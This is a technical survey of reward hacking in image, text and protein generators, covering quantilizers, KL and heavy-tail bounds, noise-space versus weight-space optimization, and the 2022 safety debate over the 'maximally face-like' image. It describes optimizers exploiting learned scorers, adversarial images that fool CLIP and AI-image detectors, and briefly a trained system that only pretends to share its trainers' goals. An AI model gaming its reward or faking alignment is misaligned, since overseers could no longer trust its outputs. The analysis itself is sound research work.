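Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule with the cap built in, called a quantilizer. It ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, weighted by how likely each action was originally. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected cost of ordinary sampling, and choosing from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times. One could approximate the 1 per cent rule for images by generating 1,000, keeping the 10 with the highest scores and returning one of those at random.

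For a given cap, a quantilizer achieves the highest possible average score because it gives the top-scoring outcomes as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-100 and a top-1-per-cent quantilizer both have k = 100. If all scores differ, the best of 100 outscores a fresh random image 99.0 per cent of the time, and the quantilizer's choice does so 99.5 per cent of the time.

According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how far the scorer underrates outcomes. Without this limit, large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the original distribution. The average error then looks harmless, but selection keeps mostly the overestimates. For image scorers, a small average error is therefore not enough, and one has to know the average overrating c.

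Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. Quantilizers did better on the true objective than full optimizers in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one of the control tasks. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, and even there it did not strictly hold, because the trained networks only approximated an ideal quantilizer.

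MIRI also notes that the result depends heavily on the base distribution and that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose someone keeps the best of ten images for each of 100 prompts. This selection makes each image at most 10 times as likely, but it can make a particular combination of 100 images up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Harm that adds up image by image still grows at most tenfold, but there is no useful bound on harm that depends on the whole collection, such as a loss of variety.

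### Gradient search has no such cap

A gradient search returns a single noise vector, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so no finite k is large enough. Carey makes this point about any rule that picks one action from a continuum, including rules that maximize a weighted sum of the score and closeness to the demonstrations.

Random starting points do not restore the cap, because the search can move them all to the same place. Suppose the noise is a single number z, the score falls by 5 for every unit of distance between z and 4, and the images near z = 4 are bad. About 2.7 in 100,000 ordinary draws land within 0.1 of 4. Gradient ascent with small steps ends within that range from every starting point, so the probability of a bad image rises about 36,000-fold, to 1.

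The usual penalty on improbable noise, z²/2, does not change the result here. The slope of the penalized score is 5 − z below z = 4, which is still positive, and it is negative above 4, so the search still ends at z = 4. In the earlier toy case, where the error was a narrow spike, gradient ascent avoided the spike from nearly every starting point. Without a cap, the outcome depends on the shape of the scorer's errors, which the person running the search does not know.

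### What a KL limit guarantees

The KL divergence of p′ from p is the average of log(p′/p) over images drawn from p′. If p′/p is capped at k for every image, the KL divergence is therefore at most log k. But even when the KL divergence is low, a few images can be far more likely under p′ than under p, as long as they remain a small share of the images drawn from p′.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the standard bound for errors of limited size. Suppose that the error r(x) − q(x) always lies in some interval of width M. The average of such a quantity can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ give to any one set. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). The expected gap between score and true quality therefore changes by at most

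M · √(KL/2).

For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula can be far too high when a few outputs are common, though earlier papers treated it as exact. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate for generators that almost never repeat an output.

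With n = 16, the formula gives a KL divergence of 1.84, which limits the change in the gap to 0.96M. The gap can never change by more than M, so this is almost no guarantee. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for total variation that lowers the bound to 0.78M, which is still weak. Even for the better of two images, the bound is 0.25M. Limiting the change to at most a tenth of M with the KL bound would require a KL divergence of 0.02 or less.

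The KL limit does worst on rare errors. Take an error set with a base probability of 2 in 100,000, raise its probability to P, and scale everything else down evenly. The KL divergence is then

P · log(P/e) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − e)).

This reaches 1.84 at P ≈ 0.22. A distribution with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 could therefore produce an exploit 22 per cent of the time, nearly 700 times as often as best-of-16 itself, which does so at most 0.03 per cent of the time.

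Both kinds of limit on the noise also apply to the images. Eyring and colleagues explain that passing two distributions through the same fixed generator cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The cap still holds because any set of images has the same probability as the set of noise vectors that produce it. Limiting the noise distribution therefore constrains the images, whereas checking that one optimized vector looks typical does not.

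### Errors with heavy tails

The KL bound assumes that M is finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what can happen without that assumption when language models are trained against a learned reward. They call a quantity heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are models with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If true quality has light tails, the gain in score in such a model can come entirely from error.

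The construction makes huge errors slightly less rare. Suppose that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

| Errors made more likely | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.003 |

The second change does a hundred times as much damage as the first, with a quarter of the KL divergence. If the error instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising its average by 150 would require a KL divergence of at least 11,250.

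A cap on probability rules out both changes, since they make the errors a million and 10¹⁴ times as likely. The average error in this example starts at 1.5, so with a cap of k = 50 it could not exceed 75. Kwa and colleagues' result for strict selection is consistent with this. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, keeping an ever smaller top-scoring share of samples brings their average true quality back to that of ordinary samples, but not below it.

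Many image scorers produce bounded scores, which cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. CLIP's cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, and a classifier's confidence lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that an error can still behave as heavy-tailed in practice if its limit is far above its usual size.

One study looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones with modest rewards. Using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so worse errors may exist.

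Light-tailed error does not by itself make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. In their counterexample, the error depends on quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except where quality lies between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outcomes in that middle range with large positive errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected outcomes approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that whether optimization backfires depends critically on the tail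 of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

### One optimum for noise and weights

With a KL penalty, an ideal noise policy and ideal weight tuning produce the same distribution of images, and the proof is short. The penalized objective is the average score minus α times the KL divergence from p. Define the reweighted distribution

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(x)/α) under p. Substituting this into the objective for any other distribution p′ gives

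average score − α · KL(p′ ‖ p) = α · log Z − α · KL(p′ ‖ p*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p′ = p*.

The same argument in noise space gives q*(z) = N(z; 0, I) · exp(r(G(z))/α) / Z. To see what images this noise produces, take any set A and write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The probability that an image falls in A is

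(1/Z) · average over ordinary z of 1[G(z) in A] · exp(r(G(z))/α)
= (1/Z) · average over ordinary x of 1[x in A] · exp(r(x)/α)
= p*(A).

The middle step only renames G(z) as x, which is valid because ordinary images are what G makes from ordinary noise.

In a small example, reweighting the noise gives the same image probabilities as reweighting the images directly. Of four equally likely noise values, two produce image A, one produces B and one produces C. Let exp(r/α) be 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. The four noise weights become 1, 1, 2 and 4, so A, B and C have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Reweighting the images directly multiplies their original probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 by 1, 2 and 4. The results are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 2, gives the same probabilities as before.

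Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* that the derivation does not require G to be smooth or invertible, so it covers GANs, VAEs and flow models. They argue that noise space is often easier to work in because the target distribution tends to be smoother there. In one of their examples, the target has well-separated peaks in data space, while the corresponding distribution in noise space is easier to sample. The search space therefore affects how easily an optimizer reaches p* but does not change p* itself.

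The share of exploits in p* depends on α. If one image in a million is an exploit with a score of 5 and all others score 0, exploits make up 0.015 per cent of the reweighted images with α = 1, 2.2 per cent with α = 0.5 and 99.8 per cent with α = 0.25. When scores have a maximum, the reweighting makes no image more than exp((maximum score − average score)/α) times as likely.

### Where the equivalence fails

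The identity concerns whole distributions, so it does not apply to a search for one noise vector. In such a search, the choice of space can change which output is optimal. A search that penalizes improbable noise looks for the peak of q*, which the generator need not map to the peak of p*. For example, let z be standard normal, let G(z) = exp(z), and let every output have the same score. The most probable noise is z = 0, which gives the output 1, but the density of the outputs is highest at exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

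Imperfect optimization is another limit. By the formula for the objective, a run that falls short of the best possible value by s ends at a KL divergence of s/α from p*. With α = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.02 points means a divergence of 2, and many very different distributions are that far from p*. The search space can affect which one a run reaches.

Practical penalties are also approximate. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* replaces the KL divergence with a squared difference between two flows and drops the weighting that the exact formula requires. Approximation can matter even more for weight tuning, because the outputs of a GAN with a short code form a thin surface, and moving them off that surface makes the true KL divergence infinite. An exact penalty would prevent any such move, so if tuning does move outputs off the surface, the penalty was inexact or absent.

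Finally, the trained policy may be unable to represent q*. For a policy that adds a change f(z) to the noise, Eyring and colleagues' squared-length formula for the KL divergence is accurate only if the change is gentle. Their proof limits its error to

d · (−log(1 − L) − L),

where d is the number of noise entries and L, which must be below 1, limits how much f can differ between two vectors, relative to the distance between them. For 16,384 entries, the limit is about 0.8 with L = 0.01 but 88 with L = 0.1. A policy with L = 0.01 changes the distance between any two noise vectors by at most 1 per cent. It can shift the whole cloud of noise, but it cannot split it into separate clusters, even if q* has several.

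A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step creates a similar restriction. Venkatraman and colleagues include all of that noise in z. A policy that controls only the starting vector cannot reweight the noise added later, so in general it cannot reach p*.

### Larger spaces and greater distances

Restricting what an optimizer can represent is a possible safeguard against exploitation. Wahi compares weight training, selection among samples and prompt revision for language models, and proves that if one method can produce every distribution that another can, the first method's largest possible gap between score and quality is at least as large as the second's. Similarly, every generated image is also a set of pixel values, so the worst exploit in pixel space is at least as bad as the worst in a generator's range.

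A search space that contains another also contains every exploit in it, but an optimizer may not find those exploits. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search reached higher confidence with pattern networks than with free pixels, although the pixels could represent every image the networks drew. When neither space contains the other, they can't be ranked this way, and distance from the original distribution can't be used to rank them instead.

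Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs that all have a true quality of 0, though the scorer gives the second a score of 1. One method can keep the original probabilities or change them to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Another can keep them or change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. The first method's change has a KL divergence of 0.280, about 20 times the second's 0.013, but it makes the overrated output less likely. The first method's largest expected gap between score and true quality is therefore the 0.333 it has with the original probabilities, while the second method can raise the gap to 0.4 by making the overrated output more likely.

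In another calculation, Wahi compares best-of-n with a restricted method that can only shift probability along one fixed direction, and by a limited amount. The five outputs have base probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent and true qualities of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively, so the average quality is initially 0.31.

When the scorer overrates the two rarest outputs, best-of-n first raises average quality to about 0.68, but as n grows it converges to the rarest output, which has a quality of 0.1. The restricted method cannot concentrate on that output and ends at a quality of 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, the restricted method ends at a quality of 0.04, although its average score is 0.87. Best-of-n also fails here, even at n = 2, where average quality falls to 0.18. Selecting from two samples can at most double an output's probability,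 but the overrated output already had a base probability of one half.

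## Experiments that set search spaces against the same scorer

Wahi's examples show that the effect of restricting the search space depends on where the scorer's errors lie. For a real scorer, only experiments can show where they lie. A fair experiment would keep the scorer, optimizer, budget and starting point the same, change only the search space, and judge the results by something other than the target score. The existing comparisons each meet some of these conditions.

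### One picture for ten paintings

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would match to ten famous paintings at once. Each caption gave a painting's title and artist, and the goal was to raise the lowest of the ten caption scores. They ran three searches against the same CLIP model:

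- Free pixel search started from a random image and took 1,000 gradient steps.
- Bounded pixel search started from an existing picture and also took 1,000 steps, but kept every pixel value within 15 of the original on a scale from 0 to 255.
- Latent search used the VAE decoder from Stable Diffusion without the diffusion model. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES drew about 31 random codes per round, scored their images and moved its sampling distribution towards the best ones, for 18,000 rounds.

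| Image | Range of the ten scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each real painting with its own caption | 0.27–0.33 | 0.29 |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 | 0.14 |
| Free pixel search | 0.54–0.55 | 0.54 |
| Bounded pixel search | 0.45–0.49 | 0.46 |
| Latent search | 0.32–0.38 | 0.33 |

The latent search exceeded the real paintings by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.25 for free pixel search. Freiberger and colleagues suggest two explanations, the narrower space and the lack of a gradient, but their experiment cannot separate them. The latent search scored about 560,000 images and the free pixel search only 1,000. However, each gradient gave the pixel search a direction of change for 338,688 values, while a round of evolution yielded 31 scores for a code of 7,056 numbers. Gradient ascent through the differentiable decoder would have separated the two explanations, but they did not run it.

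The latent search also produced a grainy pattern, as unrecognizable as the one from free pixel search. The most natural-looking image came from the bounded pixel search, which started from a real picture and had to stay near it. In this experiment, the starting point and the limit on change contributed more to realism than the decoder did.

Freiberger and colleagues repeated the searches with 25 ImageNet categories as captions and counted how many of the 1,250 real test photographs from those categories scored lower than the optimized image. Images from free pixel search outscored all but one photograph, those from bounded pixel search all but three, and those from latent search all but 26. The search space made little difference on this measure because all three counts were close to the maximum of 1,250.

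Changing the scorer made a much larger difference. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, which is why even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3. When the researchers shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other and ran new searches against the altered scorer, the share of photographs outscored fell to 63 per cent for free pixel search, 45 per cent for bounded pixel search and 39 per cent for latent search.

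The researchers believe such images must lie off the manifold, because realistic images cannot align so well with the text embeddings. They point out that bounded pixel search worked poorly when each pixel could change by 10 or less. They also found that one optimized image looked like its original, although the embeddings of the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. That shows how far the embedding moved, but it doesn't rule out a realistic image with the same embedding.

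### A stronger search of the same pixels

*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these three searches and added another pixel search. The new search started from a picture of sunflowers and maximized the average of the ten caption scores, while penalizing uneven scores and pixel values outside a chosen range. The average reached about 0.66 in runs of up to 50,000 steps.

This shows that pixel search can score above 0.54, but it adds nothing about latent codes. Changing the goal, starting image and optimizer settings within one search space raised the score by 0.12, more than half of the 0.21 gap between free pixel search and latent search. A different optimizer might have changed the latent result just as much.

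Chen and colleagues judged image quality by eye, so their claim that the images stayed clear is weak evidence. A colour test is more informative. Removing the colour lowered the CLIP scores of their optimized images by 63.2 per cent on average, but those of the originals by only 8.5 per cent. Images from the other three searches, including the search in the VAE's latent space, also lost a lot of their score. Searches in different spaces may have exploited a similar sensitivity to colour.

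### Pixels against codes and noise

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) use gradients to search the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE. They encode a real image, change its latent code to increase a classifier's error, and penalize the result if its pixels move too far from the original. They report that pixel searches often produce fine noise that stops working after resizing or cropping and seldom fools other classifiers.

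However, the latent search also averages over random resizing and cropping and regularly smooths the latent code. Fort and Whitaker found that random shifts help pixel searches too, so the latent space may not be the only reason for the result. An exploit that fools other networks is harder to catch, because it may also fool a second scorer used as a check.

Zhou and colleagues attacked the same CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images by searching over pixels and over initial noise. They then trained a detector on the results of each search to see which had found errors more useful for training. Without this training, the detector's average accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark of images from various generators, was 79.19 per cent. Training on results from every pixel attack raised it, but by much less than training on results from the noise search.

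That fits the idea that noise searches find more general errors. But the noise search also gave the detector more varied training images, because a change to the noise can alter the whole picture, while the pixel attacks could change each value only slightly.

### Different parts of the same noise

The cleanest comparison of search spaces is within the initial noise. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a wavelet transform to split SDXL's noise into coarse and fine patterns. The coarse part has 1/256 as many coordinates as the whole. The paper optimizes the aesthetic predictor's score over different sets of coordinates, each time with the same optimizer and 200 scored images. The optimizer generates ten images at a time, fits a Gaussian to the noise of the best ones and draws the noise for the next ten from it.

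| Coordinates that the search could change | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| Coarse patterns only | 6.49 |
| All the noise | 5.96 |
| Fine patterns only | 5.84 |
| A random subspace as small as the coarse part | 5.66 |

Ordinary SDXL images averaged about 5.2. The random subspace did worst, so having fewer coordinates was not enough to help. The coarse coordinates are useful because they influence the image more. Ye and colleagues found that equal-sized changes to the noise alter the output steadily less as their frequency rises.

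The full noise space contains every image available to the coarse search, so the coarse search can only have scored higher because 200 images were too few for this optimizer to search the full space. In the main experiments, keeping the best of 200 random images scored 6.35, well above the optimizer's score when it could change all the noise. As with Nguyen and colleagues' pattern networks, restricting the search space made the search more effective.

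Ye and colleagues argue that the restriction also prevents reward hacking, because it blocks the fine changes that gradient searches exploit. Their comparison of subspaces reports only the target score, so it cannot test this claim. A rise from 5.96 to 6.49 could mean better images or more exploitation of the aesthetic predictor.

### How Noise Policy Optimization works

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* has the most extensive comparison between weights and noise. Its method, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), trains a policy to sample from the reweighted noise distribution q*. The policy is a small flow model that turns Gaussian noise into another noise vector, z₀, which is fed to the frozen generator. Before training, z₀ is ordinary Gaussian noise, so the generator produces its usual images.

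In each round, the policy draws 64 noise vectors and the scorer rates the resulting outputs. Each vector gets an advantage A, which is its score minus the average of its group. The method then mixes z₀ with fresh noise ε at a random time t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

A flow model that produces z₀ often should predict the velocity ε − z₀ at this point. Apart from a factor that depends on t, training minimizes the average of

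A·ρ·‖v(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖² + λ‖v(z_t, t) − v₀(z_t, t)‖².

Here v is the policy's predicted velocity, v₀ is the prediction that yields ordinary Gaussian noise, and ρ corrects for drawing the samples from a slightly older policy. When A is positive, training reduces the prediction error, which makes z₀ more likely, and a negative A does the opposite. The last term keeps the policy close to ordinary noise. Like DDPO, the method needs only scores, not their gradients.

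### Weights against a noise policy on images

The researchers compared NPO with Flow-GRPO and FAV-B, two methods that tune the generator's weights. FAV-B makes small random changes to the generator's outputs to estimate which direction raises the score, then trains the generator to move its outputs in that direction. All three methods had about 14 million trainable values. The researchers generated 16 images for each of 45 animal prompts and repeated the training five times.

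They checked the results with ImageReward and LPIPS, neither of which was a target. LPIPS measures variety as the perceptual distance between images made from the same prompt. The table gives averages for SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image generator, using four sampling steps.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
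| FAV-B, tuning weights | 6.22 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO, tuning weights | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| NPO, choosing noise | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |

NPO achieved about three quarters of Flow-GRPO's gain with no loss on either check. Flow-GRPO's images matched their prompts less well and were somewhat less varied, though its ImageReward results differed widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.39). Because Flow-GRPO also reached a higher aesthetic score, the table does not show how the two methods compare at equal scores. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the penalties, and report that NPO had the better trade-off at every strength they tried.

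With one sampling step, NPO raised SANA-Sprint's aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.55, but neither weight-tuning method raised it. Because those two methods failed to optimize the score, their results reveal little about how easily a search over weights can exploit the scorer.

The researchers also tested how far each method can push the generator by rewarding small compressed files, a reward that does not use a learned scorer. Flow-GRPO reduced the file size by 78 per cent, but the images lost nearly all connection to their prompts, with ImageReward falling from 0.98 to −2.00, and variety fell from 0.64 to 0.11. NPO reduced the file size by 64 per cent and also did considerable damage, with ImageReward and variety both at 0.32. NPO did not change the generator's weights, so everything it produced was still within the generator's original range.

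### A noise policy against a search for each image

NPO and per-image noise searches reached similar aesthetic scores with SD-Turbo and one sampling step. ZeNO is a noise search that estimates the gradient from random changes.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Time per image, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 6.09 | 1 |
| Best of 32 random images | 6.57 | 44 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 43 |
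| ZeNO | 6.50 | 543 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 2.6 |

These times exclude training the policy, which is worthwhile only if people then generate enough images. More importantly, the comparison includes no ImageReward or variety figures. The scores are close enough for a fair test of quality, but without an independent measure nobody can tell whether one method exploited the predictor more than another.

### Text and proteins

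For text, the generator was ELF, a flow model that writes passages of 1,024 tokens. The scorer was a language model that estimates the probability that a passage is about a given topic. Perplexity, which is low when another language model finds the text easy to predict, measured fluency. Entropy measured the variety of words. These are the results for science:

| Method | Topic score (target) | Perplexity | Entropy |
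|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| FAV-B, tuning weights | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, tuning weights | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| NPO, choosing noise | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

The very low perplexities are a bad sign, because repetitive text is easy to predict. One of Flow-GRPO's late samples consisted entirely of full stops. Entropy was so low that most of its other texts must have been nearly as repetitive. The learned scorer still gave them an average of 0.59, so Flow-GRPO was clearly exploiting it with off-manifold text.

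NPO avoided this failure while scoring much higher, so weaker optimization doesn't explain its better quality. But perplexity and entropy don't measure whether its texts were really about science. One text cites the "journal Journal of Science Science", a phrase that might get a high topic score while saying little about the subject. Simply picking the best of 64 ordinary texts did as well as the policy here, with an average score of 0.96.

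For proteins, a generator produced backbones, the folded chains without their side groups. The target formula rewarded a varied mix of helices, sheets and coils, with extra weight on sheets. To check plausibility, the researchers used one program to design eight amino-acid sequences for each backbone and another to predict how each sequence would fold. They counted a backbone as designable if at least one predicted fold was within 2 ångströms of it.

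| Method | Structure score (target) | Designable | Similarity between backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | −0.86 | 44% | 0.35 |
| FAV-B, tuning weights | −0.70 | 13% | 0.33 |
| Flow-GRPO, tuning weights | 0.01 | 0% | 0.28 |
| NPO, choosing noise | 0.81 | 30% | 0.57 |

Flow-GRPO stopped producing designable backbones, even though it reached a lower score than NPO. On average, 30 per cent of NPO's backbones were still designable, but the standard deviation between training runs was 29 percentage points, and each run was measured on only 32 backbones. NPO's backbones also became much more alike. Because the target is a fixed formula, these failures are examples of drift and loss of variety, not of errors in a learned scorer.

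### What the noise-policy comparison did not match

NPO and Flow-GRPO differ in training method as well as search space. The researchers ran a version of GRPO on the noise policy, which comes closer to isolating the search space. The image results below are for SANA-Sprint.

| Target | GRPO on weights | GRPO on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, one step | 6.27 | 6.48 |
| Aesthetic score, four steps | 6.67 | 6.43 |
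| Politics score | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Science score | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Protein structure score | 0.01 | −0.37 |

Neither search space gives consistently higher scores. The researchers measured quality for the weight version but reported only target scores for the noise version, so the study's closest comparison of the two spaces can't show whether they differ in exploitation.

They also tried the reverse, adapting two training methods similar to NPO's so that they update the generator's weights. Both reduced the variety of the images, which makes it less likely that Flow-GRPO's training method alone caused its problems. The adaptations were makeshift, though, because the original methods were designed for generators with many sampling steps.

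Flow-GRPO may be poorly suited to fast generators. During training, the researchers had to add noise after each sampling step, but they tested the generator without that noise. They also chose every method's settings by the target score alone, excluding runs whose score fell. For Flow-GRPO on SANA-Sprint, they therefore used the weakest nonzero KL penalty. Liu and colleagues preserved image quality with the same method on a slower generator, but they tuned the penalty to keep the divergence small.

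### Noise Hypernetworks

Eyring and colleagues had already compared tuned weights, a trained noise network and per-image search, this time using the scorers' gradients. Their noise network is a copy of the generator with added low-rank weights. It outputs a change f(z) to the noise, which is zero at the start, and training minimizes the average of

½‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z))).

All three methods optimized the same weighted sum of ImageReward, HPS v2.1, PickScore and CLIP's caption score. The independent measure was GenEval, which checks objects, colours and positions. Training used one sampling step, and the table also gives results for SANA-Sprint with more steps.

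| Method | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Tuned weights | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Noise network | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Tuning the weights made the images match their prompts less well, and more sampling steps widened the gap. The noise network improved the images at every setting. It needs one extra network pass per image, but the extra computation does not explain the improvement, since the original generator reached only 0.73 with four steps.

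With one step, per-image search did better still. ReNO reached 0.81, and choosing the best of 50 random images reached 0.79. Here, searching more intensively for each image brought more real improvement, at least on the properties GenEval measures.

The comparison between weights and noise is uneven because the noise network's training penalized large changes, while the weight tuning apparently had no matching penalty. This difference reflects a practical advantage of noise, since the exact KL penalty is infeasible for a tuned fast generator. However, the comparison doesn't show how well tuned weights would do with an approximate penalty.

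The other problem is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for both methods in the GenEval comparison. In a simpler experiment, the researchers rewarded redness, calculated as the red value minus the average of green and blue. Weight tuning soon produced pure red images at the noise network's rate of 0.001, so they reduced the rate for weight tuning to 0.0001. Even then, ImageReward fell much more with tuned weights than with the noise network. Using the same rate can be unfair when the same step has a much larger effect on a generator's weights than on its noise, and some of the damage in the GenEval comparison may have come from training too fast.

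### An experiment that would isolate the search space

None of these experiments runs all four searches (pixel, latent, noise and weight) against the same learned scorer, and no other published study appears to do so. A latent diffusion model would make this possible. Each image it generates has a starting noise vector, a latent code, pixel values and a set of weights that produced it, so all four searches could start from the same image. Researchers could tune the weights separately for each image, as Christensen and colleagues did, and also once for many prompts, to see what sharing the weights changes.

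Each search should use gradient ascent with its own tuned step size, since a step of 0.1 has a different effect on a pixel than on a weight. Repeating the experiment with a gradient-free optimizer would show whether the ranking of the search spaces depends on the optimizer. Freiberger and colleagues left this question open because they used gradients for pixels and evolution for latent codes.

The main comparison should be between images with equal target scores. In the toy case, the pixel search ended with a true quality of −2,500, while the search through the slightly tilted generator ended at −0.08 with a score of 0.56. With small steps, the pixel search passes that score when its quality is about −0.88. This is still worse than −0.08, but most of the final difference arose because the pixel search continued to higher scores. Zhai and colleagues' comparison of MIRA with Direct Noise Optimization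 has the same problem.

A second comparison should give every search equal compute, counting both the compute used to train a noise policy or tune a generator and the compute used on each image. This would show how much each method exploits the scorer in practice. A search space could look safe in this comparison only because it is slow to search, and more compute would remove that protection.

To measure exploitation, the researchers would need scorers that no search had used as a target, preferably with a different architecture and different training data, so that they are less likely to share the target scorer's errors. Human raters should also compare the images without knowing which method made them, and judge separately whether an image looks realistic and whether it is better on the quality the scorer is supposed to measure. These two judgments would help distinguish off-manifold exploits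 from on-manifold ones. Raters should also see whole sets of images, to catch a loss of variety or a shift in the race of the people shown.

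## The argument in AI safety over the maximally face-like image

In 2022, AI safety researchers argued about whether an AI that learned human values as well as image generators learn faces would be safe. Much of the disagreement was about whether such an AI would sample from what it had learned or search for the highest score.

### Faces and fragile values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably ruin humanity's future. One premise is that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with goals only slightly different from ours would create a future worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended this premise in 2009 with the example of an AI that learns everything people want except their dislike of boredom, and so might repeat one perfect moment forever.

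Grace objects that this example removes a whole component of value and is little evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows StyleGAN portraits, have obvious flaws, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before machines could learn such things from examples.

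Grace accepts that limited data leaves some error in what a system learns, and that a trained system might only pretend to share its trainers' goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. But she thinks that if the system isn't pretending, the error may be no worse than the differences between one person's values and another's.

### The faciest image

Ronny Fernandez asked several people for their reactions on Twitter. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but that the "faciest possible thing" they could come up with would not look much like a human face. Another of the brief objections was that an AI might learn a human concept without anyone being able to make that concept its goal.

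One commenter took the "faciest" image to mean the most probable one. They set StyleGAN2's random inputs to zero, where the inputs' probability density is highest, and got a normal face. They expected the same from diffusion models, but Tang and colleagues later found that zero noise produced nothing discernible in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

Soares did not mean the most probable output. Another commenter compared the problem to writing an excellent essay. The most probable essay under a language model may be a single word repeated over and over, but people want the essay that is best by some measure of quality, so the measure has to stay accurate when someone searches hard for high scores. Building such a measure is much harder than learning what typical essays look like, and a face generator's success is not evidence that anyone has done it.

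The training labels also give a reason to expect the image a face detector scores highest to be odd. They distinguish faces from other things but don't rank ordinary portraits by how face-like they are, so the ranking among images that are clearly faces depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

People may have the same weakness. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, expected that an image optimized to excite the face-detecting circuits of a human brain would look monstrous too. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues) studies a milder error, the tendency to see faces in coffee stains and clouds. These resemblances arise by chance rather than through a search, so they support Pope only weakly. But if Pope is right, a system could have learned what a face is and still give its highest score to a strange image, so Grace could be right about learning and Soares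 about maximizing.

### Sampling good outputs instead of maximizing

The main reply to Soares was that image generators don't maximize a face detector at all. A diffusion model samples from a learned distribution, and more training makes its samples more realistic, not more extreme. On this view, the way to get a good essay is to sample from the distribution of good essays,

p(x | good) = p(x) · c(x) / C,

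where p is the distribution of ordinary essays, c(x) is the probability that a scorer gives to x being good, and C is the average of c over ordinary essays. Since c(x) is at most 1, no essay becomes more than 1/C times as likely as before. This is the cap on probability discussed earlier, with k = 1/C.

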